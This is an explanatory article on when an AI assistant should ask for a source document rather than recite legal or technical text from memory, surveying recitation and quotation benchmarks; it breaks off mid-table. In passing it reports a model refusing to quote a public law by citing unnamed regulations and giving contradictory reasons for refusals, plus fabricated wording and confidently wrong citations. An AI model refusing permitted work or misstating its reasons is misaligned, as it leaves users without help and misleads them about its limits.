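# When an AI assistant should ask for the source document instead of answering from memory

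## What does it mean to ask for the source document?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a statistical system that has learned from a vast body of text which words tend to follow others. Most questions people ask an assistant have many good answers, worded in different ways. But a lawyer who wants a section of a statute, or a programmer checking one line of a software specification, needs the exact words of a particular text. These are exact-wording requests, and an answer to one is useful only if it matches the source document, meaning the authoritative text in the version that applies. The assistant often does not have that document.

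Suppose the manager of a small firm asks an AI assistant, "What exactly does clause 14.2 say about notice?" The manager means a supply contract but has not attached it. In this invented example, the clause reads, "The Customer may terminate this Agreement on 60 days' written notice, except during the Initial Term." The assistant could reply in four ways.

The assistant can recite, which means giving the wording from memory. It might answer that under clause 14.2 "either party may terminate this Agreement on 30 days' written notice". That sounds like a notice clause, but it gets the parties and the number wrong and omits the exception. Because the model never had the contract, this is fabrication, meaning invented or altered wording presented as the source's own. If the firm has connected the assistant to its files, it can instead retrieve the contract and copy out the clause. It can also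 give a gist answer, a description labelled as a description, such as that notice clauses in supply contracts usually fix how far ahead notice must come and in what form. This is true but nearly useless to the manager, because it covers only notice clauses in general. Or it can make a source request, telling the manager that it does not have the contract and asking for clause 14.2 or the whole file. With no files to search, this is the best of the four options, because the manager has the contract and can paste the clause in a few seconds.

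### Memory, context and retrieval

Models easily make mistakes when reciting a text because they keep no separate copies of the texts they learned from. During training, developers run text through the model and adjust billions of numbers, called parameters, so that it better predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Afterwards, only the parameters remain. To produce any reply, including a recitation from memory, the model uses its parameters to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

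The chance of an exact recitation is therefore the product of the chances of getting each token right. If a clause has 60 tokens and the model has a 99 percent chance of getting each one right, given that the earlier ones were right, the chance of an exact clause is 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 55 percent. Real probabilities vary from token to token, but a long exact passage always needs near-certainty at almost every token. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) also points out that a model that has memorised a text may hold many near-exact variants of it at once, differing only in punctuation or minor syntax.

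When the model gets a token wrong, the wrong token tends to fit the sentence about as well as the right one, because training selected for that fit. *CLaw* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on reciting Chinese national statutes and examined the errors of DeepSeek-R1, the best performer overall. In a Patent Law provision, DeepSeek-R1 replaced the "procedures, time limits" of a confidentiality review with "specific measures". It began Article 45 of the Advertising Law correctly but continued into fines that belong to Article 64, and a reader without the statute could not tell where the text switched.

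The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, gives a simpler example in its 27 October version. An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters that a computer derives from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears in enough programming tutorials for a model to recall it, but the hash of "gremlin" does not. One of the wrong answers in the document gives the hash of "hello" for "gremlin", which looks as plausible as the correct hash because it has the right length and kind of characters.

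A model generates an exact recitation the same way it generates an inaccurate one. A quiz item in *PatchLens* (2026), a study on explaining language models to non-experts, describes a model that gave a true answer by generating it from patterns in its training, without looking anything up. Asking the model how sure it is helps somewhat. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but varied enough between equivalent prompts to change decisions that depended on it. Asking twice and comparing the answers doesn't reliably catch errors, because independent attempts often repeat the same one.

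Context, unlike memory, is the text the model can read during the conversation, including the user's messages, attached files, and search results. Once clause 14.2 is in the context, the model can copy it, whether or not the clause was in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports that when the prompt already contains a passage, capable models reproduce it at essentially the same rate whether or not they were trained on it. This is why asking for the source can work even for a contract that no model has trained on.

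The system can fill the context by retrieving text from a database or the web, or the user can supply the text. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, distinguishes these two routes from each other and from "parametric" approaches, which draw on memory alone. For the manager, the difference is who picks the document. A search may turn up last year's draft, whereas the manager presumably knows which contract the firm signed.

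A model can still rely on memory when the relevant text is in its context. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models on facts such as the capitals of countries, with statements in the prompt that contradicted what the models had memorised. Changing only the phrasing of the question could change a model's reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points. So a model with the clause in its context can quote it exactly, but isn't guaranteed to.

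### What the model can have seen

How reliable a recitation is depends first on whether the training data contained the text. The manager's contract is the simplest case because it is private, and no model has trained on it. A recited clause might still match by luck, since lawyers reuse standard wording, but standard wording will get the details that the parties negotiated wrong.

A technical standard behind a paywall is harder to judge. The official text costs money, but drafts, older editions and quoted paragraphs circulate freely, so a model may have learned one clause correctly, another in a superseded form and a third not at all. Amended statutes raise a similar problem, since the model may accurately remember a text that is no longer law. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested two models with 115 questions about German provisions that had changed after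 the models' training data ended. The prompt gave the models a fixed sentence to use when the information was insufficient. Without access to the statutes, ChatGPT-5.1 never used that sentence, and it earned full marks for applying the right version in only 14 percent of cases. Claude Sonnet 3.7 used it 22 times and earned full marks for the version in 5 percent. Newer models have later cutoff dates, but legislatures keep amending statutes after those dates too.

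A model has a real chance of reciting a text that appeared many times in its training data, such as the First Amendment to the United States Constitution. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) gave two models, Comma and DFM, the beginnings of passages from their training data and checked whether they produced the true next 50 tokens. They succeeded in about 1 percent of attempts for passages that occurred once in the data, and in 45 to 49 percent for passages that occurred ten times or more. The high figures rest on only 26 passages, but the gap is large enough that the direction is hardly in doubt. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel so thoroughly that it could produce the whole book nearly word for word. Most of the models in that study had not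 memorised most of the books.

How often a passage is repeated matters more here than how famous its source is. A famous code of law has obscure paragraphs that hardly anyone quotes. In *GPBam*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 200 provisions that German courts or model exam solutions cite often, and even on these the models differed in how much they could recite.

### When the words matter and when the gist will do

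Misremembering a few words of a legal or technical text can do harm, because a small change in wording often changes the meaning substantially. The table below gives invented examples. Each altered text would pass as a fair memory of the original.

| Change | Source document | Altered text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shall" becomes "may" | The Landlord shall repair the roof. | The Landlord may repair the roof. | The landlord's duty becomes an option. |
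| Dropped exception | Tenants may not keep animals, except assistance dogs. | Tenants may not keep animals. | A blind tenant with a guide dog seems to be in breach. |
| Changed number | The Buyer must report defects within 14 days. | The Buyer must report defects within 30 days. | A buyer who reports on day 20 is too late and does not know it. |
| Lost defined term | Payment is due within five Business Days. | Payment is due within five days. | The contract's own definition of "Business Days" drops out, and the deadline moves. |
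| Repealed version | A permit lasts three years. | A permit lasts five years. | The holder misses the renewal date, relying on words that used to be law. |

Real statutes change in these ways. Prior and colleagues based one of their questions on a German rule that required a tenant to object to an eviction notice "in writing", which means with a handwritten signature. Since January 2025 the rule has required only "text form", which includes email. In another case, the legislature raised the cap on an auditor's liability for negligence from 1 million to 1.5 million euros, which determines whether a client who lost 1.2 million can recover all of it. In a third, a police officer ordered a blood sample in March 2017 without asking a judge. This was unlawful, because the exception allowing such orders for certain traffic offences only came into force that August. Anyone relying on today's statute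 would conclude the opposite. Sometimes the old version applies, so an assistant needs to know when the events took place to choose the right one.

Many requests about the same documents don't require exact words. A student who asks what the First Amendment protects wants an explanation, and a good paraphrase may be more useful than the original. A founder who has never signed a supply contract may ask what a notice clause is for. A rough test is whether the answer would still be correct if its key words were replaced with synonyms. The word "exactly" is a weak guide, since someone who asks "what exactly is a notice clause?" wants the gist. Other questions depend on the wording without mentioning it. The tenant in the German example asks whether an email was good enough, and the answer depends on whether the statute uses "in writing" or "text form".

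### Refusals, disclaimers and clarifying questions

Several other replies resemble a source request because they also withhold a direct answer. Unlike a refusal, though, a source request names what is missing and offers to continue once the user provides it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user holds a printed page up to the camera and wants help understanding a paragraph that glare has made unreadable. OpenAI approves of asking the user to tilt the page or read it aloud, and marks the bare reply "I can't see what you're showing me" as a violation. In a similar example with a blurry pill bottle, asking for the name of the medicine is right, while refusing and guessing ibuprofen are both wrong. The refusals that Xu and colleagues collected are worse than unhelpful. DeepSeek-R1 declined to give a paragraph of China's animal epidemic law, citing unnamed "relevant regulations", although the law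 is public. It did send the user to official websites, which is some help, but it did not offer to continue once the user had found the text.

An assistant also fails if it recites a contract clause from memory and adds a disclaimer that the user should check it against the original. The invented words appear in quotation marks, and the user can easily copy them into an email. The disclaimer covers the whole passage, so it doesn't show which words are doubtful, when the trouble may be a single number. A user who follows the advice has to fetch the contract anyway, and could have pasted it in the first place.

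Clarifying questions are the easiest to confuse with source requests, since both are questions to the user. An assistant asks a clarifying question to find out what the user means. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. They write W for the set of correct answers to a question and M for the part of W that a given model can produce. If M contains both answers, the model should ask which film the user means. For the manager's question, W has one member, the actual wording of clause 14.2, and M is empty. The model needs the document to produce that wording, however clearly the manager explains the question. Tang and colleagues let a model answer, clarify or abstain. In those terms, a source request is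 an abstention that also tells the user what the model needs in order to answer.

Asking for the source document can overlap with asking a clarifying question. If the firm has two suppliers, the assistant may need to ask which contract the manager means, and it still needs the text after the reply. "Which edition of the standard?" is also a clarifying question, and it is enough by itself only if the assistant can access both editions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) includes "version" among its six types of ambiguity. It also found that models that correctly judged a question to be ambiguous almost always answered it anyway when someone simply asked it.

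The question may also rest on a mistake. Perhaps the contract stops at clause 13, or clause 14.2 covers insurance and the notice clause is 17.1. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline to answer when they should, labels false premises separately from missing information. An assistant without the contract cannot tell which problem it has. Asking for the contract is the right reply in both cases, while reciting a clause from memory would supply a notice clause that the contract does not contain.

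Asking can also be a mistake. The assistant doesn't need to ask for clause 14.2 if the manager attached the contract at the start of the conversation, and it doesn't need the full text if the founder only wanted to know what notice clauses are for.

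## How exactly can models recite texts from memory?

An assistant that could reliably recite every public text would need to ask only for private ones, such as the manager's contract. In 2023 a leading model, OpenAI's GPT-3, fell far short of that when tested on the United States Code, the official collection of federal statutes. In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) asked it for the text of ten randomly chosen sections from each of the Code's 53 titles, and it recited none of the 530 sections exactly.

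The answers all looked like federal law, with the formal style of Congress and often numbered subsections. Some had the gist of the right section, but with part of the language missing and part invented. Many had the gist of a different section. Even without the usual penalty for short answers, the average answer scored about 7 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the short word sequences two texts share.

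Blair-Stanek and colleagues also ranked the sections of each title by how closely GPT-3's answer resembled them. The requested section came first in only 8 of the 530 cases. If the section number had no effect on the answer, the requested section would rank halfway down on average. It ranked 48 percent of the way down. GPT-3 could imitate a statute, but the section number in the question had almost no effect on which section it imitated.

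Later models do much better, but the size of the improvement is harder to measure because the usual way of scoring a recitation can give high scores to dangerous errors and low scores to harmless answers.

### What the scores measure

Exact match, the strictest score, counts a recitation only if all of it is right. This suits requests for exact wording, but it gives zero to both a statute with one wrong word and a pure invention, so researchers often measure overlap with the original text instead. The tests of German and Chinese law discussed below mostly use ROUGE-L, an overlap measure from research on automatic summaries.

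ROUGE-L is based on the longest common subsequence of the answer and the source, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision (P) is the length of this series divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall (R) is its length divided by the number of words in the source. The score is 2PR / (P + R), which runs from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for identical texts. Some papers multiply it by 100.

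Suppose a lease reads, "The tenant shall not be liable for damage." The table scores three invented answers against those eight words.

| Answer | What is wrong with it | P | R | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant shall be liable for damage | It reverses the meaning | 7/7 | 7/8 | 0.93 |
| The tenant shall not be liable for damage caused by fire, flood, frost or ordinary wear | It adds an invented limit | 8/16 | 8/8 | 0.67 |
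| This provision frees the tenant from liability for damage | Nothing, if labelled as a gist answer | 4/9 | 4/8 | 0.47 |

The accurate paraphrase scores about half as high as the recitation that drops "not" and so makes the tenant liable. In longer texts, a missing "not" lowers the score even less. A 60-word clause with one word dropped still scores 0.99.

A fabricated recitation can also get a middling ROUGE-L score, because legal texts share so much stock phrasing. In the invented recitation of clause 14.2 ("either party may terminate this Agreement on 30 days' written notice"), eight of the 11 words appear in the same order in the real clause, which has 16 words. The recitation scores 0.59, even though the model had never seen the contract, got the parties and the number wrong, and left out the exception.

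### How well current models do

For the German test, Zubaer and colleagues gave each model only the name of a law and the number of a provision, such as section 154 of the code of administrative court procedure, and asked for the text. They used two sets of provisions, the 100 that German courts cite most and the 100 cited most in sample solutions to practice exam cases. The table shows average ROUGE-L scores, out of 100, for a selection of the 32 models.

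| Model | Provisions courts cite most | Provisions exam solutions cite most |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.97 | 74.54 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.83 | 74.92 |
| Mistral Large | 50.54 | 56.46 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.06 | 50.82 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.41 | 21.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.20 | 7.42 |
| Median of all 32 | 17.1 | 20.6 |

Two models were far ahead of the rest, and only three of the 32 scored above 50 on the provisions that courts cite. The comparison at the top is slightly uneven because Claude Opus 5 ran inside an agent harness, which is software that adds its own instructions, while the other models received only the prompt. The transcripts show that Claude could access only the file containing the prompt, so it didn't look the provisions up. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost three of its 200 answers to server errors, which is too few to matter.

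A score of 90 is impressive for recall, but it doesn't show whether a lawyer could use the answers. It could come from 90 perfect recitations and ten worthless ones, in which case most of the quotations would be safe to use. It could also come from 100 recitations that each get five words wrong in every fifty, and then none of them would be safe.

Low scores are ambiguous too. The prompt required models to give the provision's current text word for word or, if they couldn't, the most detailed summary they could. A score of 17 might therefore reflect an honest summary, an outdated text or a fabrication, and ROUGE-L doesn't distinguish between them. The prompt also prohibited caveats, opening remarks and questions to the user, so models weren't allowed to ask for the source. GPBam is therefore evidence about what models can recall, not about what they would do if they were free to ask.

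Xu and colleagues tested ten older models on Chinese law and found a similar spread. They built CLaw from all 306 national statutes in every available historical version, divided into 64,849 entries by article, paragraph and subparagraph. Each request included the law's name, its date and the location of the passage to recite. Doubao-1.5-Pro recited best, with a ROUGE-L score of 0.555.

Doubao's answers needed an average of 47.8 single-character corrections to match the official text. Xu and colleagues equate this with about one error in every eleven characters, but that rate looks too low, since it would require entries of more than 500 characters. *LeKUBE* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024), a test of ways to update a model's legal knowledge, puts the average article of China's Criminal Law at about 136 characters.

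Lan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark*, asked 26 systems for 3,165 provisions on labour law and related matters. Tencent's Hunyuan-turbo scored highest at 0.66, GPT-4o scored 0.17, and the lowest score was 0.01. These figures aren't directly comparable with the German ones, because ROUGE-L depends on how the scorer divides up the text and written Chinese has no spaces between words. The best current models would probably do better than those in either Chinese test.

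A model that can't recite a provision may still be able to paraphrase it. On CLaw, GPT-4o had a BLEU score of only 0.018, against 0.451 for Doubao, so it reproduced almost none of the statutes' phrasing. The gap was much smaller on BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning as well as wording, at 0.592 against 0.808. Xu and colleagues conclude that models like GPT-4o can often paraphrase Chinese law but rarely reproduce it. BERTScore is a loose measure, since two texts on the same subject can score well even if they disagree on a detail. Still, the result suggests that a model can give passable answers about the gist of a statute it quotes poorly.

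### Where the errors fall

Some recitations get the words wrong, while others give genuine text that belongs somewhere else, an error that is harder for a reader to notice. DeepSeek-R1's answers on CLaw include many examples.

When asked for Article 63 of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which bars pedestrians from climbing over road barriers, the model gave all of Article 62 and then Article 63 word for word. Everything in the answer was real law, but anyone quoting it as Article 63 would be misquoting. When asked for the second paragraph of Article 25 of the Administrative Litigation Law, the model gave the second and third paragraphs, and when asked for the third, it gave the fourth.

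In another answer, DeepSeek-R1 used the wrong version of the law. When asked for a paragraph of the 2017 Civil Procedure Law that makes judges answerable for taking bribes, it gave an older rule about asking a court to reconsider whether a judge should step aside.

Other answers mixed accurate and altered text. DeepSeek-R1 recited Article 172 of the Criminal Procedure Law correctly, then added sentences adapted from Article 234. The real Article 234 sends certain seized property to the state treasury, but the model's version sends it to the court. In the worst example, DeepSeek-R1 replaced Article 48 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, which lets foreigners with permanent residence live and work in China, with a rule requiring people stranded by natural disasters, equipment failures or traffic accidents to report to the police. Xu and colleagues could not find this rule in any version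 of the law.

The model also gave contradictory reasons for refusing some requests. It declined to give a law from April 2024, saying its training data ended in July 2024, which is after the law came out. It declined to give a law from December 2023, saying its training data ended in October 2023. At most one of those dates can be right, but a user who received only one of the refusals might have believed its explanation.

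Models also confuse the numbers in the reverse task, where they are given a passage and must identify where it appears in the law. On CLaw, the best model named the correct article for 58.8 percent of passages. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy for the article and paragraph together was about a third of accuracy for the article alone. DeepSeek-R1 was better than Doubao at finding the right paragraph but came fourth at reciting, so the two skills are partly separate. An assistant that correctly says which section governs a question may still misquote it.

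GPT-3 had made the same kind of near miss. Given the text of a section, it named the title and section correctly in 68 of 530 cases. In another 265, it named the right title but the wrong section. It gave a section number in 250 of those 265 cases, and 100 of those numbers were within nine of the correct one.

Three years later, Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, found that newer models could name the article governing a given matter almost perfectly for a famous law but very badly for an obscure one. The famous law was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, and the obscure one was Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. The test did not ask for the articles' wording. It used three free models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, and every prompt let the model answer that no such article exists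 or that it was unsure.

When a question had a correct article, the models named it 94 to 100 percent of the time for the GDPR, but only 7, 13 and 40 percent of the time for the Saudi law. Most of the other answers about the Saudi law cited a wrong article instead of choosing "unsure". Because of usage limits, Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned responses, including just 55 from Gemini. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

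The wrong answers were plausible. On answerable questions about the Saudi law, 40 percent of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one, and the most common error was being off by one. When prompted for a confidence score, the models gave 0.8 or more for 91 percent of the fabricated citations. The average score was 0.91 for fabricated citations and 0.95 for correct answers, so no cut-off could remove the fabricated citations without also removing most of the correct answers.

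Some questions had no correct article because the law contained no such rule. The models correctly abstained on 89 percent of these questions for the GDPR and 50 percent for the Saudi law. This difference makes sense, since recognising that a law lacks a rule requires knowing the law fairly well. But it means the models abstained least reliably on the law they knew least about, and an "unsure" option in the prompt is not enough to fix that.

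### What makes an exact recitation likely

Repetition in the training data is the explanation with the strongest support. The experiment with Comma and DFM already showed a wide gap between passages that occurred once and those that occurred ten times or more. The GPT-3 test also supports this explanation. GPT-3 identified the exact source of 13 percent of randomly chosen sections, but eight of nine sections central to people's income tax. Blair-Stanek and colleagues suggest that people write about those sections far more often.

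Wang and colleagues come closest to a controlled demonstration. They had annotators from law schools invent amendments to 180 provisions of China's Criminal Law and Civil Code, so that no model could have seen the new wording. Four models then tried to recite the amended provisions, and none got more than 1.1 percent exactly right. The researchers then fine-tuned the models, training them further on requests to recite a provision by number, each followed by the amended text. After four passes through these examples, three of the models recited 77, 93 and 94 percent of the provisions exactly. The fourth, ChatLaw, recited less than 1 percent.

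So a model can learn exact wording if developers train it hard enough on the text. But the conditions were favourable, because the model had only 180 provisions to learn and the training examples were phrased like the test. A lighter form of fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added parameters, had almost no effect even after six passes.

The training also didn't teach the reverse task, identifying a provision from its text, and such training can damage a model's existing ability to do this. Baichuan2 could say where an amended text belonged in 51 percent of cases before the training and 41 percent afterwards. Another technique, Self-Edit, got Baichuan2 to recite all 180 provisions exactly, but when the researchers then gave it a text and asked which provision it was, only 2 percent of its answers named any provision.

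Training on a whole field of law gave a smaller but still large gain. Lan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 51,236 examples about labour law, including statute recall, and its recitation score rose from 0.19 to 0.56. The eight existing Chinese legal models in the same test scored between 0.01 and 0.26, so a legal model won't necessarily recite law well.

How often courts cite a provision is a poor measure of how often its text appears. The median model in GPBam did slightly worse on the provisions that courts cite most than on those from the exam solutions. One likely reason is that judgments often give only a provision's number. Claude Opus 5 did better on the most-cited provisions, so the difference may also depend on each developer's training data.

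Longer passages are harder to recite exactly because the chance of an exact copy is the product of the chances of getting each token right. A model that gets each token right 99 percent of the time would recite a 300-token section exactly only about 5 percent of the time. To have an even chance, it would need about 99.8 percent accuracy on each token.

Length isn't the only thing that affects recitation, however. Xu and colleagues found that models recited undivided articles better than they recited single paragraphs and subparagraphs, even though the latter are presumably shorter on average. To recite one paragraph out of five, a model has to remember the words and also start and stop in the right places, and DeepSeek-R1's answers often started or stopped in the wrong place.

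Language seems to matter mainly as a sign of what the training data contained. The four models that recited best on CLaw came from Chinese developers, which would make sense if their training data included more Chinese law. But the two models that recited German law best came from American companies. EuroLLM, a model built for the official languages of the European Union, scored only about 10 and 12 on the two German sets. Soofi-S-Isar, whose developers gave German extra weight in training, scored about 26 and 25, above the median but far behind the leaders.

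Alrajeh tested the effect of language more directly by asking every question in both Arabic and English. The differences were small, with Nemotron and Gemini doing better in English and GPT-OSS doing better in Arabic. A compliance officer in Riyadh would gain little by switching to English, because the models' knowledge of the Saudi law is weak in both languages.

A more capable model isn't always better at reciting. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 52 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of general ability and Mistral Large scores 16, yet Mistral Large recited both sets of German provisions better. Across all the models, though, those that recited the exam provisions better also tended to write better exam essays, with a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Memorizing the provisions probably wasn't what made the essays good, since supplying the cited statutes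 raised essay scores by only 2 to 6 points.

Later amendment is the one problem that repetition makes worse. A provision that stood unchanged for decades has had time to be quoted in many textbooks, websites and judgments, while its replacement may be only a few months old when a model's training data ends. A model that has memorised the old text well will recite it accurately even though it is no longer law.

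ROUGE-L scores barely drop when a model recites an outdated version of a law. If an amendment replaces one word in a 40-word provision, a perfect recitation of the old version still scores 0.975. Zubaer and colleagues scored answers against a copy of German federal law from February 2026, and their averages would hardly change if a model recited a few slightly outdated provisions. Repeal is easier to test, because any answer that presents a repealed provision as having content is wrong. In Alrajeh's test, two of four answers about a repealed article of the Saudi law described what it supposedly governs. Four answers are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that current models make this error.

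All of these tests used laws, which are fairly easy to recite because governments publish them for free and many websites copy them. Models are likely to recite paywalled standards and building codes less accurately, since fewer complete copies circulate. Public software specifications probably fall in between, because a few lines appear in thousands of tutorials while long stretches are almost never repeated.

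Llama 3.1 70B can recall nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel, but such recall is unusual even for famous books. Scripture is among the most repeated texts, but its many translations differ by a few words per verse. A model could easily begin a verse in one translation and finish it in another, and a reader who knew the passage only roughly would not notice.

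## Does having the document lead to correct quotation?

Once the manager of the small firm pastes in the supply contract, the assistant no longer has to remember clause 14.2. It still has to find the clause, copy all of it, stop where it ends, and say so if the contract has no clause 14.2. Most current models copy short passages almost perfectly, but they are less reliable at the other steps.

### Are the quotations genuine?

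The most direct evidence on copying comes from medicine. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models sections of four American clinical guidelines, on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and asked them 222 questions. After every clinical claim, the model had to name a section and quote a short passage from it word for word. For each question, all the models received the same sections, so differences in search ability did not affect the comparison.

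A program then looked for each quotation in the section the model had named, a method known as string matching. A quotation could pass in any of three ways:

- **Exact:** every character matched.
- **Normalized:** the texts matched after the program ignored capital letters and differences in spacing, dashes and quotation marks, and removed reference markers, bullets and table formatting.
- **Elided:** the quotation contained an ellipsis, and the pieces around it appeared in the section in the same order.

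The table shows results for eight of the models. The last column covers only claims with at least one genuine quotation, and gives the share that the quotations fully supported.

| Model | Quotations | Exact match | Passed in any way | Claims fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 682 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,065 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 717 | 93.0% | 99.2% | 73.8% |
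| GPT-5 mini | 673 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 79.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 845 | 97.4% | 99.1% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 960 | 94.3% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 783 | 44.8% | 69.0% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 450 | 55.8% | 66.2% | 36.2% |

Eleven of the 14 models had pass rates above 94 percent. The other three, all lightweight models, scored between 66 and 79 percent. Even the best recitations from memory are far less accurate than the top models' quotations from a supplied text, so supplying the text clearly helps.

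The two relaxed tests suit clinical guidelines but are too lenient for contracts. Ignoring capitals makes "Business Days" and "business days" identical, although the capitals show that the contract defines the term. The elided test is worse, because it would pass "The tenant shall ... be liable for damage" as a quotation from a lease that reads "The tenant shall not be liable for damage". Few quotations in the study passed this way (7.3 percent for GPT-4.1 mini and 2.1 percent or less for the others), but a check on legal wording should require the exact characters.

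### Do they support what the assistant says?

A genuine quotation can still fail to prove the sentence it accompanies. Zhang and colleagues had another model judge whether each claim's quotations supported all of it, part of it or none of it. In total across all 14 models, the quotations fully supported 3,902 of 7,049 claims, or 55 percent, and partly supported nearly all the rest. They gave no support to 118 claims and contradicted only two.

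In one typical case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation. The passage it quoted supported the aspirin and the dose but did not mention 12 weeks. In other cases, the model overstated a recommendation, for example by changing "should" to "must".

The supplied sections supported most of these claims, but the quotations included too little of the evidence. When a model searched the sections for what was missing, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37 to 85 percent. Asking for quotations that cover every point of a claim helped most models, but the quotations still left out some of the available evidence.

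Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases and agreed closely with the judge, so the broad pattern is probably sound. However, the researchers generated every question from a passage in the guidelines, which made the test easier because the models rarely had to say that the answer was missing.

This matters to the manager when the assistant explains the clause as well as quoting it. The assistant might quote clause 14.2 accurately but add that notice must go by registered post, which the clause does not require. The quotation marks would make the whole answer look verified, including the false requirement.

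### Finding the clause and stopping at its end

In the clinical test, models chose which passages to quote. The manager has already chosen clause 14.2, so the assistant must find it and copy the whole clause and nothing more.

In 2024, models often misquoted documents they had been given. In *BLT*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2024) gave models witness transcripts with numbered lines and asked for the exact text of one line. In one example, GPT-4o was given only 15 lines and returned line 6 instead of line 7. It answered 84 percent of these questions correctly when the transcript was one or two pages long, but only 10 percent at 120 pages or more. With subsections of federal statutes, its accuracy fell from 91 percent on the shortest prompts to 30 percent on the longest.

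They also tested whether memory could override the supplied text. They made a small change to a real statute, such as replacing "shall" with "may" or raising a number by one, and asked for the changed subsection. In 1,000 attempts, GPT-4-turbo returned the original wording 44 times and GPT-4o 10 times. A lawyer who pasted in a new amendment could therefore receive the old wording.

Fine-tuning on 9,900 examples largely fixed these problems. The older GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy rose from 32 to 99 percent on short transcripts and from 52 to 100 percent on short statutes. The training and test questions had the same form, which made the task easier, but the result shows that even a weak model could learn to look up a numbered passage.

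There seem to be no published BLT results for current models. A newer test in *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the manager's request. Models had to find particular clauses in company contracts and copy them into a structured format, and a single wrong character counted as a failure. Errors were surprisingly frequent across model families and sizes. The three models studied most closely, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B, are all small, so the best assistants may do better.

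The clinical test was easier because the quotations were short, averaging about 110 to 210 characters (roughly 20 to 35 words) depending on the model, and the model could choose where each one started and stopped. The contract test required the right clauses, boundaries and format, so some of the failures may not have involved wrong words. Still, a high score on short quotations does not guarantee that a model will quote a whole clause exactly.

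*When Copying Is Hard* describes two main kinds of error. In the first, the model departs from the source partway through the passage, replacing the correct token with a plausible alternative. In the second, it copies the passage correctly but continues past the end. At each step, the researchers compared the model's score for the next token in the source with its score for the best alternative. Correctly copied tokens usually scored much higher than the best alternative, while most errors of both kinds occurred where the two scores were close.

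A model can also lose its place when copying repetitive text. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) found that leading models that could copy random strings accurately failed on repetitive ones. When Qwen3.5 was asked to copy 300 identical characters, one answer was too long, one was too short and one was empty. Contracts don't contain strings like that, but many repeat nearly identical clauses, and a model could plausibly start copying one clause and finish with another.

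Models also have trouble showing where an answer came from. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about PDF documents averaging 41 pages. The models had to answer each question and mark the paragraph, table or figure that supported the answer. GPT-5.4 scored 87 out of 100 for its answers, but only 59 when the location also had to be right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 76 on the combined measure, and the best open model scored 22.5.

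Marking an exact area of a page is harder than naming a clause, so these scores may understate how well models find text. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers*, a news report on the study, reports that the Gemini 3 models found the right page more than 87 percent of the time, compared with just under 58 percent for the best open model. Scores improved when the researchers supplied only the relevant pages or the right document, by more than 13 points for one small model. Pasting in just clause 14.2 would therefore help the assistant, although a short excerpt can leave out something important.

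### What if the document does not contain the answer?

If a contract ends at clause 13 and a user asks about a later clause, the assistant should say that the contract has no such clause, but having the document does not ensure that it will. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measured how often models invent an answer in this situation. It tested 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 172 billion tokens in total.

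Roig used templates to turn a database of invented facts into documents. Because the facts were known in advance, a program could score every answer without a human or another model as judge. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details missing from a particular document, so any specific answer to them was a fabrication.

The models received sets of documents totaling about 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 English words), 128,000 tokens or 200,000 tokens, though not every model could handle the longer sets. Roig ran each test eight times at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of the next token is. The table gives each model's lowest fabrication rate across the four temperatures.

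| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
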